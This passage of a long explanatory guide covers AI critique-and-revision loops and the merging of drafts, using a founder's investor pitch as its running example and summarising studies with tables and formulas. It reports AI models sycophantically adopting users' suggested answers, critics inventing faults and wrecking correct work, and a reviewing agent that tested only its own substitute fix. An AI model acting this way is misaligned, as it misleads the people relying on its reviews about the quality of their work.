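Telling the model not to flatter the founder can also make it less receptive to correct information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on factual multiple-choice questions, giving them a suggested answer that differed from their own. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. These rates rose to 27% and 98% when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 often ignored good information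 too. Prompts against sycophancy reduced agreement with both correct and incorrect suggestions. A critic with such a prompt may therefore maintain a mistaken objection even after the founder has explained the error.

Models also followed the user's false belief about as often when only an independent grader would read the reply as when the user would. On this evidence, telling a critic that the author will never see its review is unlikely to make it more honest.

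A critic can also change its verdict when the founder objects. This is usually called caving, but an objection can also lead a model to correct a real mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee replied each time with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply before giving a final answer. The results for one of them, Qwen3-4B, on a test of general knowledge show how much the length of that reply mattered:

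| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

With more room to reason, the model abandoned somewhat more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. On a set of science questions, the share of right answers it abandoned stayed at 3.6%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 21.3% to 49.6%.

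Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to start with. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then:

```
change in accuracy = (1 - a)·c - a·k
the challenge helps when a < c / (c + k)
```

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenge helped. OLMo-2 7B had a break-even point of 74.2% on the science questions and started at 76.6%. It lost 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be chance.

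These models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a multiple-choice answer is simpler than a critique. But the arithmetic behind the rule still applies. If the critic's complaints are usually right, asking only "are you sure?" puts more good complaints at risk than bad ones. When the founder disputes a complaint, she should give the critic her reasons and let it answer at length.

### A critic that rejects too much

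A critic can also be too severe. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on sequences of calls to outside software, some with an error and some without. The weaker models tended to classify correct steps as errors, which the paper calls *over-reflection*.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) traced how such mistakes affected the final answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and solved 52. A critic saw each problem and Gemini's solution, but not the correct answer. It either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique, and after a rejection Gemini revised once.

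Three critics reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI; and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems on its own.

| | Gemini | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
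| Final accuracy, from 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Mathematics is very different from business writing, but an answer key can prove that a critic was wrong to reject a solution. If a critic rejects the founder's opening paragraph and she disagrees, there is no answer key to show who is right.

Gemini caught the most errors, but its six-point improvement was smaller than the 12-point improvement with gpt-oss-20b. Gemini's improvement could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two, but the improvement with gpt-oss-20b almost certainly was not. To see why catching more errors did not bring more improvement, Tanveer sorted the rejections by outcome. A *repair* turns a wrong answer into a right one, *damage* turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a *miscorrection* replaces one wrong answer with another. Sometimes the revision made no change.

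| After the rejection | Gemini | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 12 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 |
| Miscorrection | 23 | 12 |
| No change to a wrong answer | 9 | 3 |
| No change to a right answer | 15 | 1 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

Gemini's self-review damaged only three of 100 answers, but as critic it had wrongly rejected 18 right ones. As author, it kept 15 of those and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 with the same result, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% it had with no review. Low damage can therefore mean only that the author didn't act on the critiques. A loop should record how often the author acts on a critique, because a different author or a firmer instruction to follow feedback could lead to more right answers being damaged.

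The false critiques could be quite convincing. Gemini rejected a correct answer of 17 with an argument about the nine-point circle of a triangle, then changed it to 7. This kind of compliance also occurs outside mathematics. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gave agents false accusations about correct work and let them choose a remedy. According to the summary in Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), agents damaged correct work in six kinds of task, including coding.

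Tanveer calls the study a controlled pilot, and it has several limitations. The 2% false-rejection rate for gpt-oss-20b comes from one case in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. A limit on the provider's service cut off 16% of the model's reviews, which then counted as acceptances. That lowered its recall and may have hidden some false rejections. To save space, all the critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. The experiment cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another model family or because it was better at checking these problems.

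### How often a rejection is right

Nearly half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, which raised the critics' precision. Suppose instead that a founder or an editor has 100 drafts, only 10 of them faulty, and that the critics' rates stay the same.

Gemini would reject 8.5 of the faulty drafts on average (85% of 10) and 31.5 of the sound ones (35% of 90). Only 8.5 of its 40 rejections would be right, or 21%. The other critic, gpt-oss-20b, would reject 5.6 faulty drafts and 1.8 sound ones, so 76% of its rejections would be right. In general, with p as the share of drafts that are faulty:

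```
precision = p·recall / (p·recall + (1 - p)·false-rejection rate)
```

| Faulty drafts in 100 | Precision, Gemini | Precision, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (as in the experiment) | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 21% | 76% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% |

The 76% is uncertain because it depends on that single false rejection. If the model actually rejected 10% of sound drafts, precision would be 38% with 10 faulty drafts. That would still be better than Gemini's 21%, but most rejections would be wrong.

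Missed faults matter as well as precision. Gemini would miss 1.5 of the 10 faulty drafts and gpt-oss-20b would miss 4.4. If the fault might be a false revenue figure in a document for investors, the founder may well prefer to read 40 complaints and dismiss most of them. False rejections do more harm in an automated loop, where the author acts on every rejection.

The table also describes what may happen as a loop proceeds. If early rounds remove most of the real faults, the critic reviews sounder drafts in later rounds. A critic that still misses and invents faults at the same rates will then be wrong in a larger share of its criticisms, so the tenth critique of the founder's pitch deserves less trust than the first.

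Software maintainers have already had this problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed its reward programme for finding security flaws after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed ones below 5%. More critics did not necessarily help. In the study's own work, more than 80 agents, some instructed to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw that one practical test showed did not exist.

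*The self-critique paradox* (2025), by the data company Snorkel AI, reports a similar pattern over several rounds in a small test. Two models criticised and revised their answers to 50 visual puzzles five times. On the puzzles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found easy, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, which Snorkel AI attributes to invented errors. In one case, the model changed a correct answer because of a two-pixel discrepancy that wasn't there. On the puzzles it had always failed, accuracy rose from 0% to 60%, but this reflects an improvement on only three puzzles. Some of the contrast was inevitable, since scores near 100% can hardly rise and scores of 0% cannot fall.

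### What to ask the critic for

Asking a model only for a verdict, without an explanation or a fix, may reduce the number of faults it invents. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether short programs met their written requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both an explanation and a fix. By Farrag's average of their results, the models rejected 41.9% of correct programs with the first prompt and 60.7% with the third.

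Farrag repeated the study with six newer models and checked the benchmark's labels more carefully. The effect was smaller but went in the same direction for every model:

| Request | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% |
| Verdict and explanation | 14.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% |

Even these figures overstate the problem. Farrag examined the programs that the models had rejected and found that many had real defects the benchmark's tests had missed. Correcting for those lowered the false-rejection rate to 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. An apparently invented fault is therefore sometimes a real one that nobody had noticed, though this would be much harder to check in an essay.

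Asking for *faults without fixes* (the middle row) removes only about two of the extra percentage points. Most of the increase comes from asking for an explanation, and the founder can do little with a verdict alone. The stronger reason to leave out fixes is that they can break correct programs. Among the fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the closer check, 29% failed the tests or did not run. When the program was faulty, 93% of the fixes passed, so fixes are valuable once someone has confirmed the fault. The founder can ask for faults first and request a rewrite only for those she accepts. Farrag suggests a related two-step procedure, in which the diagnosis is requested only after a rejection, but notes that it is untested.

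The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. With the longest prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Asking the same model again helped less. When models reviewed a correct program twice more after rejecting it, they changed their verdict in only 28 of 167 cases.

Another option is to require the critic to quote a passage for each fault. This gives the founder something to check, and a script can confirm that the words appear in the draft. The check is needed because a model has praised lines that Guinzburg never wrote. It catches only invented quotations, though, and a critic can quote a sound sentence accurately and then misjudge it. Jin and Chen's longest prompt told models to refer to particular lines, conditions or behaviours, yet it produced the most false rejections. They did not test that instruction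 separately, so their results cannot show whether it helped. The main reason to ask for quotations is that they make a false complaint quicker to dismiss.

Someone then has to check whether the alleged fault is real. Farrag also tested a coding agent that could run programs during its review. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands, the agent first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that, so it didn't test whether the original was broken. Someone reviewing a pitch makes the same mistake if they like the critic's smoother paragraph and therefore conclude that the old one was faulty.

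The founder can also *allow the answer "no change needed"*. This removes the suggestion that there must be a fault, as did the neutral prompt that reduced the harm in Tao and colleagues' experiment. But the model may still reject right answers. Tanveer's critics could accept any solution, and Gemini still rejected a third of the right ones. In a small test by Lee, telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on how often it gave up right answers. The option can also make the model too lenient again, as with ChatGPT's feedback on maths in Self-Refine.

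Put together, the founder's request might look like this:

```
Below is a 500-word pitch for investors in a start-up.
List any faults that would make an investor less likely to agree to a meeting.
For each fault, copy the exact passage and explain the problem in one or two sentences.
Do not suggest rewrites.
If nothing meets this standard, answer "no change needed".
```

It leaves out who wrote the pitch, how she feels about it and how many faults to find. Whether to start the critic in a fresh session is a separate choice.

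A user can test a critique prompt before relying on it. She can change a number so that two sentences contradict each other and see whether the critic notices, which is how *ProReviewer* measured recall. Ten such tests would give her a rough detection rate for that kind of error. False rejections are harder to measure because she needs a text that knowledgeable readers already agree is sound, and even then they may have missed something.

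### Training a critic on the revisions it leads to

Developers can train the critic instead of changing its prompt. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded critiques for the quality of the revisions they led to. For each draft, a critic wrote four critiques, and the author model wrote five revisions in response to each one. A judge model compared every revision with the original draft twice, once in each order. A critique's *utility* is the average of its ten results, where a win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Training then makes critiques with high utility more likely.

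The method, RCO, worked better than rewarding critiques that a judge preferred. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, RCO raised average utility on new tasks from 75.8% to 84.3%, as judged by GPT-4, while training on preferred critiques lowered it to 72.9%. Revising without any critique scored 72.6%, so the untrained critic had added only 3.2 points.

People also compared the revisions, using 200 responses in dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. They preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques in 49% of comparisons and those that followed the untrained critic's in 26.5%, with the rest tied. Their opinions of the critiques were a poor guide to their opinions of the revisions. They preferred RCO's critiques to those of Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, by 50.5 percentage points, but to those of the critic trained on preferred critiques by only 8.5. RCO's lead for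 the resulting revisions was about 20 points in both cases, so a critique that reads better may be no more useful to the author.

The reward can reinforce invented faults because it depends on whether the revision wins, not on whether the complaint was true, and an author can improve a draft after a false complaint. It also gives the critic little reason to leave a good draft alone. A critique that leads to no change can score only 0.5, while one that prompts a cosmetic edit the judge likes can score 1. Training with this reward could therefore produce a critic that always finds something to change. Yu and colleagues did not report false-rejection rates, which would show whether that happened.

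A model called CompassJudger-2 takes a different approach. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, trained it to pick the better of two responses and rewarded it when its verdict matched a known label. Revisions played no part in the reward. They tested afterwards whether its critiques helped other models revise, using three sets of open-ended chat questions. Average scores out of 100 rose for all three authors:

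| Author | First answer | After critiques from CompassJudger-2 | After critiques from RISE-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 48.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | 58.6 | 59.5 | 56.9 |

RISE-Judge is also trained to judge, but two of the three answering models gave worse answers after revising with its critiques. Training a model to give verdicts evidently doesn't guarantee useful criticism. The gains with CompassJudger-2 are modest and measured against the unrevised answers, so a second attempt without a critique might have produced part of them.

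## Merging versions: when to blend and when to choose

After a few rounds of criticism and revision, the founder may have several pitches worth keeping. Suppose three models have each written one. Two open with the size of the market, and the third opens with a customer who dropped a larger competitor two weeks into the pilot. The founder can keep one pitch whole (*selection*) or have a model merge all three (*synthesis*, or blending).

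The pitch has room for only 500 words, which limits what a blend can keep, though blending seems safer because she doesn't have to throw away anything good. An equal merge gives each of the three drafts about 170 words. It probably opens with the size of the market, because two of the drafts began there, and doesn't mention the customer until the third paragraph, in a single sentence.

### Why a blend keeps something from every draft

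The request is part of the cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had several models answer a question and another model combine the answers. They told the combining model that some answers might be wrong, but also that its response "should not simply replicate the given answers". A model that follows that instruction can't return the best answer unchanged, even when the other answers can only make it worse.

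In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) asked a model to merge drafts into a text that "combines the strength of each of them". In early trials, they found it important to also tell the model to discard the worst parts. They later matched phrases in the merged texts to drafts from five models and found material from all five, including the model whose drafts were the least favoured.

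Ideas that appear in only one draft are the most likely to disappear. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions without looking anything up. Another model, Grok 4.6, merged the three answers, either in one step or by first writing detailed notes and then working only from those. A judge model scored every answer against a checklist. The table shows how often the blends met a criterion, depending on how many of the drafts had met it:

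| Drafts that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Met by two-step blend | Met by one-step blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The two-step blend kept almost every point that appeared in all three drafts, but only about half of those that appeared in just one, even though the researchers had told Grok that agreement between drafts does not make a claim true. Some of the loss may be noise in the scoring, since a point the judge credits to only one draft may be a borderline case that the same judge would mark differently on another reading. Even so, if the founder merges drafts, an idea that appears in only one of them, such as the customer who switched, may be lost.

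### When one member of a team is right

Losing a distinctive idea does the most harm when the draft that had it was right and the others were wrong. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four models that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. The transcripts show how models behave when they have to reconcile different views, although discussion isn't the same as merging drafts.

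Three of the tasks came from research on human groups. In two, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. Each task has a correct ranking, and the team's error is the total number of places by which its items or candidates are out of position. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking.

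They wanted to know whether teams failed to *identify* the expert or failed to *use* the expert, so they told some teams who the expert was and didn't tell others. The difference in error between the two conditions is the error that comes from not knowing whom to trust. Any error that teams with a named expert add to the expert's own comes from not using what the expert knows.

| Average error | Expert alone | Team with expert named | Team with expert not named |
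|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 14.8 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| Yacht fire | 20.0 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Student president | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Naming the expert made a clear difference only in the student election, and even there the team did much worse than the expert alone. The prompt's instructions were to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change an item only for a specific reason, and avoid compromising or averaging. For the Moon task, an automatic search found a better prompt, which reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8. But that prompt amounted to an instruction for the other members to copy the expert, whose own error was 13.6, and copying leaves no reason to hold a discussion.

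When all four members had the expert's information, their average error on the Moon task was 16.2, close to that of an expert working alone, so discussion alone didn't cause the errors.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their experts because the other members sought compromise instead of deferring. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list and explained that spacesuits already control temperature. Another member called these "valid points" and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify such turns, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. Teams fell further short of the expert when non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student election) and came closer when non-experts deferred more (−0.44 and −0.68). The yacht task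 showed the same tendencies, but too weakly to rule out chance. These are correlations, and a discussion that was already going badly could have produced more compromises. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert.

The models in these tasks were small and old (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini). For five standard benchmarks, the researchers used mixed teams, some with much stronger members such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. There, Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% against the best member, a result that is easy to misread. The "best member" is whichever model got the particular question right, so the comparison is with someone who always knows whom to believe. The table adds a comparison with the strongest single model on each benchmark:

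| Correct answers (%) | Team | Strongest single model | Team with expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The teams scored between 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points below the strongest model, and on four of the five benchmarks the gap was 2 points or less. When the researchers named the expert for each question, the teams beat that model on four benchmarks, but this isn't possible in practice because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the expert. The results in the last column are also partly luck, since four guesses at a multiple-choice question are more likely to include the right answer than one. The ranking tasks are therefore good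 evidence for the claim in the paper's title, but the benchmarks are only weak evidence for it.

Compromise may also limit the harm from bad advice. In a separate test on the two survival tasks, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's result barely changed, perhaps because the others diluted bad advice just as they diluted good advice. If the founder can't tell which of her drafts is poor, blending them gives her some protection against picking it.

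All of these tasks have right answers, so it is clear who the expert is. That isn't clear for a pitch, and the experiments can't show that averaging two openings does as much harm as averaging two rankings. They do show that an instruction not to compromise only weakly prevents compromise.

### A direct comparison on open-ended work

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared selection with blending on 42 tasks, including poetry, policy advice, summaries and code. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a draft. Then either a panel of three other models chose one, the three writers voted, or Claude Sonnet merged the drafts. The panel compared each result with a single baseline answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 50% means the method did as well as the baseline.

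| Method | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Panel chooses among three models' drafts | 81% | 61% |
| Panel chooses among three Claude Opus drafts | 51% | 50% |
| The three writers vote | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet blends the three models' drafts | 18% | 31% |

The 81% is inflated because the judges who chose the winning draft also graded it. Suppose all the drafts are equally good and a judge has consistent tastes. The judge picks its favourite of three drafts, then compares it with a fourth, the baseline. The baseline will be the judge's favourite of all four a quarter of the time, so the chosen draft wins 75% of the comparisons without being any better.

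Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with judges that had not taken part in the choice. The differences between the methods shrank by between 53% and 67%. For example, selection's lead over blending fell from 63 points to 30.

Circularity probably doesn't explain all of that. The two independent judges behind these figures called ties in 77% and 50% of their comparisons. The researchers left out a third judge, which called a tie almost every time. Each tie counts as half a win, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. The blend's win rate also rose, from 18% to 31%, although the original panel had never selected the blend and so had no earlier choice of its own to favour. The order of the methods stayed nearly the same, so selection's advantage looks real, but its size is uncertain.

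The comparison was also somewhat biased against blending, because Claude Sonnet wrote the merged version while Claude Opus, a stronger model, wrote the baseline. Some of the loss may therefore be due to the weaker model rather than to blending. No humans rated the results, which matters most for the poems and stories.

### How good a judge has to be

Selection from a mixed team pays only if the judge is good enough. Maryanskyy and colleagues give a simple formula for this, which requires four averages over a set of tasks:

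```
B = quality of the best single model
M = quality of all the team's drafts
O = quality of the best draft on each task
P = quality of the drafts the judge picks

s = (P - M) / (O - M)
```

The last line measures the judge. A judge that picks at random has s = 0, and one that always finds the best draft has s = 1. Rearranging it gives P = M + s·(O − M). Selection beats simply using the best model every time when P is greater than B:

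```
M + s·(O - M) > B
s > s* = (B - M) / (O - M)
```

Suppose the best single model averages 75 points, the team's drafts average 70 and the best draft on each task averages 82. The 82 can exceed 75 because different models write the best draft on different tasks. Then s* = (75 − 70) / (82 − 70) = 5/12, so the judge has to capture about 42% of the possible gain over a random pick to match the best single model. If it captures half the gain (s = 0.5), its picks would average 76. If it captures a quarter (s = 0.25), they would average 73, and using the best model alone would be better.

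A weaker team member usually raises the threshold. If the average fell to 65 and the best drafts stayed at 82, s* would be 10/17, or 0.59. In the experiment, though, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate from 81% to 93% (61% to 73% with independent judges). Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to spot. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and it needs to be repeated before anyone deliberately adds a weak draft.

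The formula rests on two assumptions that don't always hold. One is that drafts from the same model are equally good, so a judge gains nothing by choosing among them. That fits the 50% for three Claude Opus drafts, but on another set of open-ended tasks, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that choosing among four drafts from one model raised the score by an average of 7.8 points over a single draft. Choosing among 40 raised it by 17.2. A separate model graded the drafts, although it came from the same family as one of the two judges.

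More candidates also make the judge's job harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, found that the judges were less accurate when they picked the one sound candidate from among several flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed candidate at a time. Some of that drop is expected, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more candidates. The drop was smaller when the judges compared final reports instead of the agents' whole records of work.

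The other assumption is that blending has an s of about 0, so a blend is worth no more than an average draft. This can be checked against the scores from Wu, Li and colleagues. Their three drafts averaged 62.7, 64.8 and 70.5 points, for a team mean of 66.0, and the best draft on each question averaged 72.4. The threshold is therefore (70.5 − 66.0) / (72.4 − 66.0), or about 0.71. The two-step blend scored 71.0, equivalent to a judge with an s of 0.78, and the one-step blend scored 69.1, equivalent to an s of 0.49.

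Blending was clearly better than using an average draft there, but the two-step blend's lead over Claude Opus 5 alone was too small to be reliable. Its lead over the one-step blend is also doubtful, because the one-step blend did better on the 68 questions for which the provider reported the same version of Grok for both methods.

### Experiments in which blending won

Other studies found that blending beats selection. In the *Mixture-of-Agents* method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, several models in a first layer answer a question, each model in the next layer sees all of those answers and writes its own, and a final model produces a single response. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, six open models working this way had a win rate of 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model at the time. The method did significantly worse when the final model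 picked one of the answers instead of writing a new one. Maryanskyy and colleagues overlook this test when they write that Wang and colleagues did not vary how the answers were combined.

With the same six models supplying answers, the win rate ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which of them did the merging. WizardLM's answers were the most useful to merge, but its win rate as the merger was only 52.9%. These results make it more plausible that Claude Sonnet was part of the reason the blend did poorly in the 42-task experiment.

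The drafts can all come from the same model. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) blended six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, a method they called *Self-MoA*. It won 65.7% of comparisons on the same benchmark, against 59.1% for a blend of all six models and 53.1% for a single WizardLM answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues had found the reverse, 61.3% for a blend of different models' answers and 56.7% for a blend of one model's repeated answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier study had used a weaker model for the repeated answers. In more than 200 further experiments, on tasks with right answers, blends improved with both the quality and the variety of the drafts, but depended especially on quality.

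They also tested a version suited to a loop, which merges a few new drafts at a time into the best blend so far. It repeats that blend in the prompt so that the model gives it more weight. This version worked at least as well as merging all the drafts at once.

The most direct evidence for blending comes from Khairi and colleagues, who compared it with letting a reward model pick one draft. When a large model, Command A, merged five of its own answers to open-ended prompts, the blend beat the reward model's pick in 9 of 11 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. In translation into German, Russian and Chinese, the blends scored higher on an automatic measure than the best of the five drafts, which is the most that selection could have achieved.

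Their results also suggest that blending helps less when the merging model is small or the drafts all come from one model. Small models merged badly, and replacing a merging model of 27 billion parameters with one of 111 billion still raised the win rate by 5.5 points. Results on maths were mixed. In a test on training data, blending drafts from five models scored 65.4%, against 61.0% for picking one, but with five drafts from a single model the two methods were level, at 59.0% and 58.9%. The merging model was also slightly biased towards drafts that came first, so shuffling them makes sense.

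Several differences could explain why these studies disagree with the 42-task experiment. Blending did better than a single model or a reward model, but worse than a panel of three models that chose a version and then graded its own choice. It also did worse when the merging model was weaker than the model that wrote the baseline. The type of task probably matters too, since good phrases from several translations are easier to combine than parts of different plots. But task type can't be the whole explanation, because selection beat blending in all seven of Maryanskyy and colleagues' categories, including summaries, which ought to be easy to blend. No study has yet varied the merging model, the judge and the type of task together, and other models did nearly all of the grading.

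### When to blend and when to choose

Blending makes most sense when the useful parts of one draft can be added to those of another. One of the questions from Wu, Li and colleagues asked for an analysis of New Zealand's market for structural steel. One draft had a table of employment figures, and another explained how to estimate quantities that have no official series. The blend kept both and added a warning that the figures were not official. It scored 88.1, while the best draft scored 81.7. Lists of risks, literature reviews and answers to likely questions can be combined in the same way.

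Numerical estimates are a special case, because averaging them can cancel out errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found that averaging rough numerical estimates from five small models of different kinds gave a more accurate result than the individual models did. On questions with one right answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member. Averaging repeated estimates from a single model reduced the error by only about 6%, since most of the error was a bias that all of its estimates shared. The founder could reasonably average three models' estimates of her market's size, but not their answers about whether she needs a licence.

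Choosing one draft is better than blending when the parts depend on each other, as they do in an argument, a plot, a design or a strategy. It is also better when space is tight, when one draft is clearly ahead, or when the only model available for merging is weaker than the ones that wrote the drafts. Choosing is therefore the sensible default for a 500-word pitch.

Some systems use both methods. *LLM-Blender* (2023) ranks the drafts first and merges only the top few, which keeps weak drafts out of the merged answer. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), a question-answering system, lets its judge either return the best answer or write a combined one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence that supposedly combined answers are often copies of one input, in which case blending amounts to choosing but takes more compute.

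The founder can also choose one pitch as the base and add specific things from the others. She might keep the draft that opens with the customer, add the market figure from the second draft and use nothing from the third. The merging model then sees only the base and a list of additions, so it has far less to average. The teams with a named expert, by contrast, heard every opinion and compromised anyway. The benefit of this method is inferred from those experiments, and none of these studies tested it on prose.

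### How to recognise a compromise

A compromise can read very smoothly, so the founder has to compare it with the drafts it came from. Some signs are easy to check:

| Sign in the blend | Example |
|---|---|
| A figure or position that no draft proposed | Drafts ask for €400,000 and €600,000, and the blend asks for €500,000 |
| A firm answer has become conditional | "Launch in Spain first" becomes "Spain may be an option, depending on conditions" |
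| Shared points survive and unique ones vanish | Market size is still there, but the customer who switched is gone |
| Two main arguments, neither developed | The pitch promises both the lowest price and the best service |
| Every draft has a similar share of the text | One paragraph from each, joined by "at the same time" |

The second sign needs some care, because a hedge can be an improvement. Another question from Wu, Li and colleagues was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. Two drafts got full marks for saying whether a budget of €15,000 would be enough, but the blend expressed so much doubt that it got one mark out of four. It also lost marks for declining to rank the insurers without comparing the wording of their policies, though a careful adviser without access to the policies might have declined too. The founder should ask whether the doubt comes from a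 fact about the subject or only from the drafts' disagreement.

To check for the third sign, she can list what is unique to each draft before merging and mark the items she would be sorry to lose. If the blend drops most of them, she is better off with the draft that had them. She should also compare the blend with her favourite draft, not just the average one. Similarly, the autoreason loop makes the merged version compete against the versions it came from.

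## Separating the critic from the author

Once the founder has settled on a version of her pitch, blended or not, she still needs a critic to look for its faults. The quickest option is to ask in the chat where the model wrote it. That critic sees the whole drafting conversation as well as the pitch. She can separate the critic from the author by degrees, listed here in rough order of cost:

| Critic | What the change removes | What critic and author still share |
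|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | Nothing | The conversation, the training and the tastes that come with it |
| Same model, new session, with the original request | The drafting conversation | The wording of the request, the training |
| Same model, new session, with the work alone | The request, and any statement of who wrote the work | The training |
| A different model | Part of the shared training, and perhaps some blind spots | Similar training data, and many of the same blind spots |
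| A person | The model's training altogether | Perhaps the founder's own assumptions |

The first three options cost almost the same. A new session can be the cheapest, since the critic reads only the finished work. A second model may require a second subscription, and a person takes hours or days to respond.

Hiding the drafting conversation from the critic may reduce bias, but it also removes facts the critic may need. If a founder mentioned in her third message that the company had two pilot cities, and the pitch lists three, only a critic with access to that message can find the mistake.

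### A fresh session

Song compared the first three degrees in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all: a false fact, a contradiction, a mismatch with the setting in which people would use it, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. One function, for instance, counted Saturdays as business days.

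The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each, and a program matched its findings with the planted errors. Precision here is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the critic found. F1 combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

A critic given only the work reported 4.5 faults on average, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. Its precision was about 31%, its recall 28% and its F1 29%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a critic that found every error with only 5% precision would score under 10%.

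| What the critic saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | p, against the work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| The drafting session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| The drafting session and an earlier review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good, adjusted for three comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the drafting session, but did not clearly beat a single self-review in that session, which had slightly higher recall.

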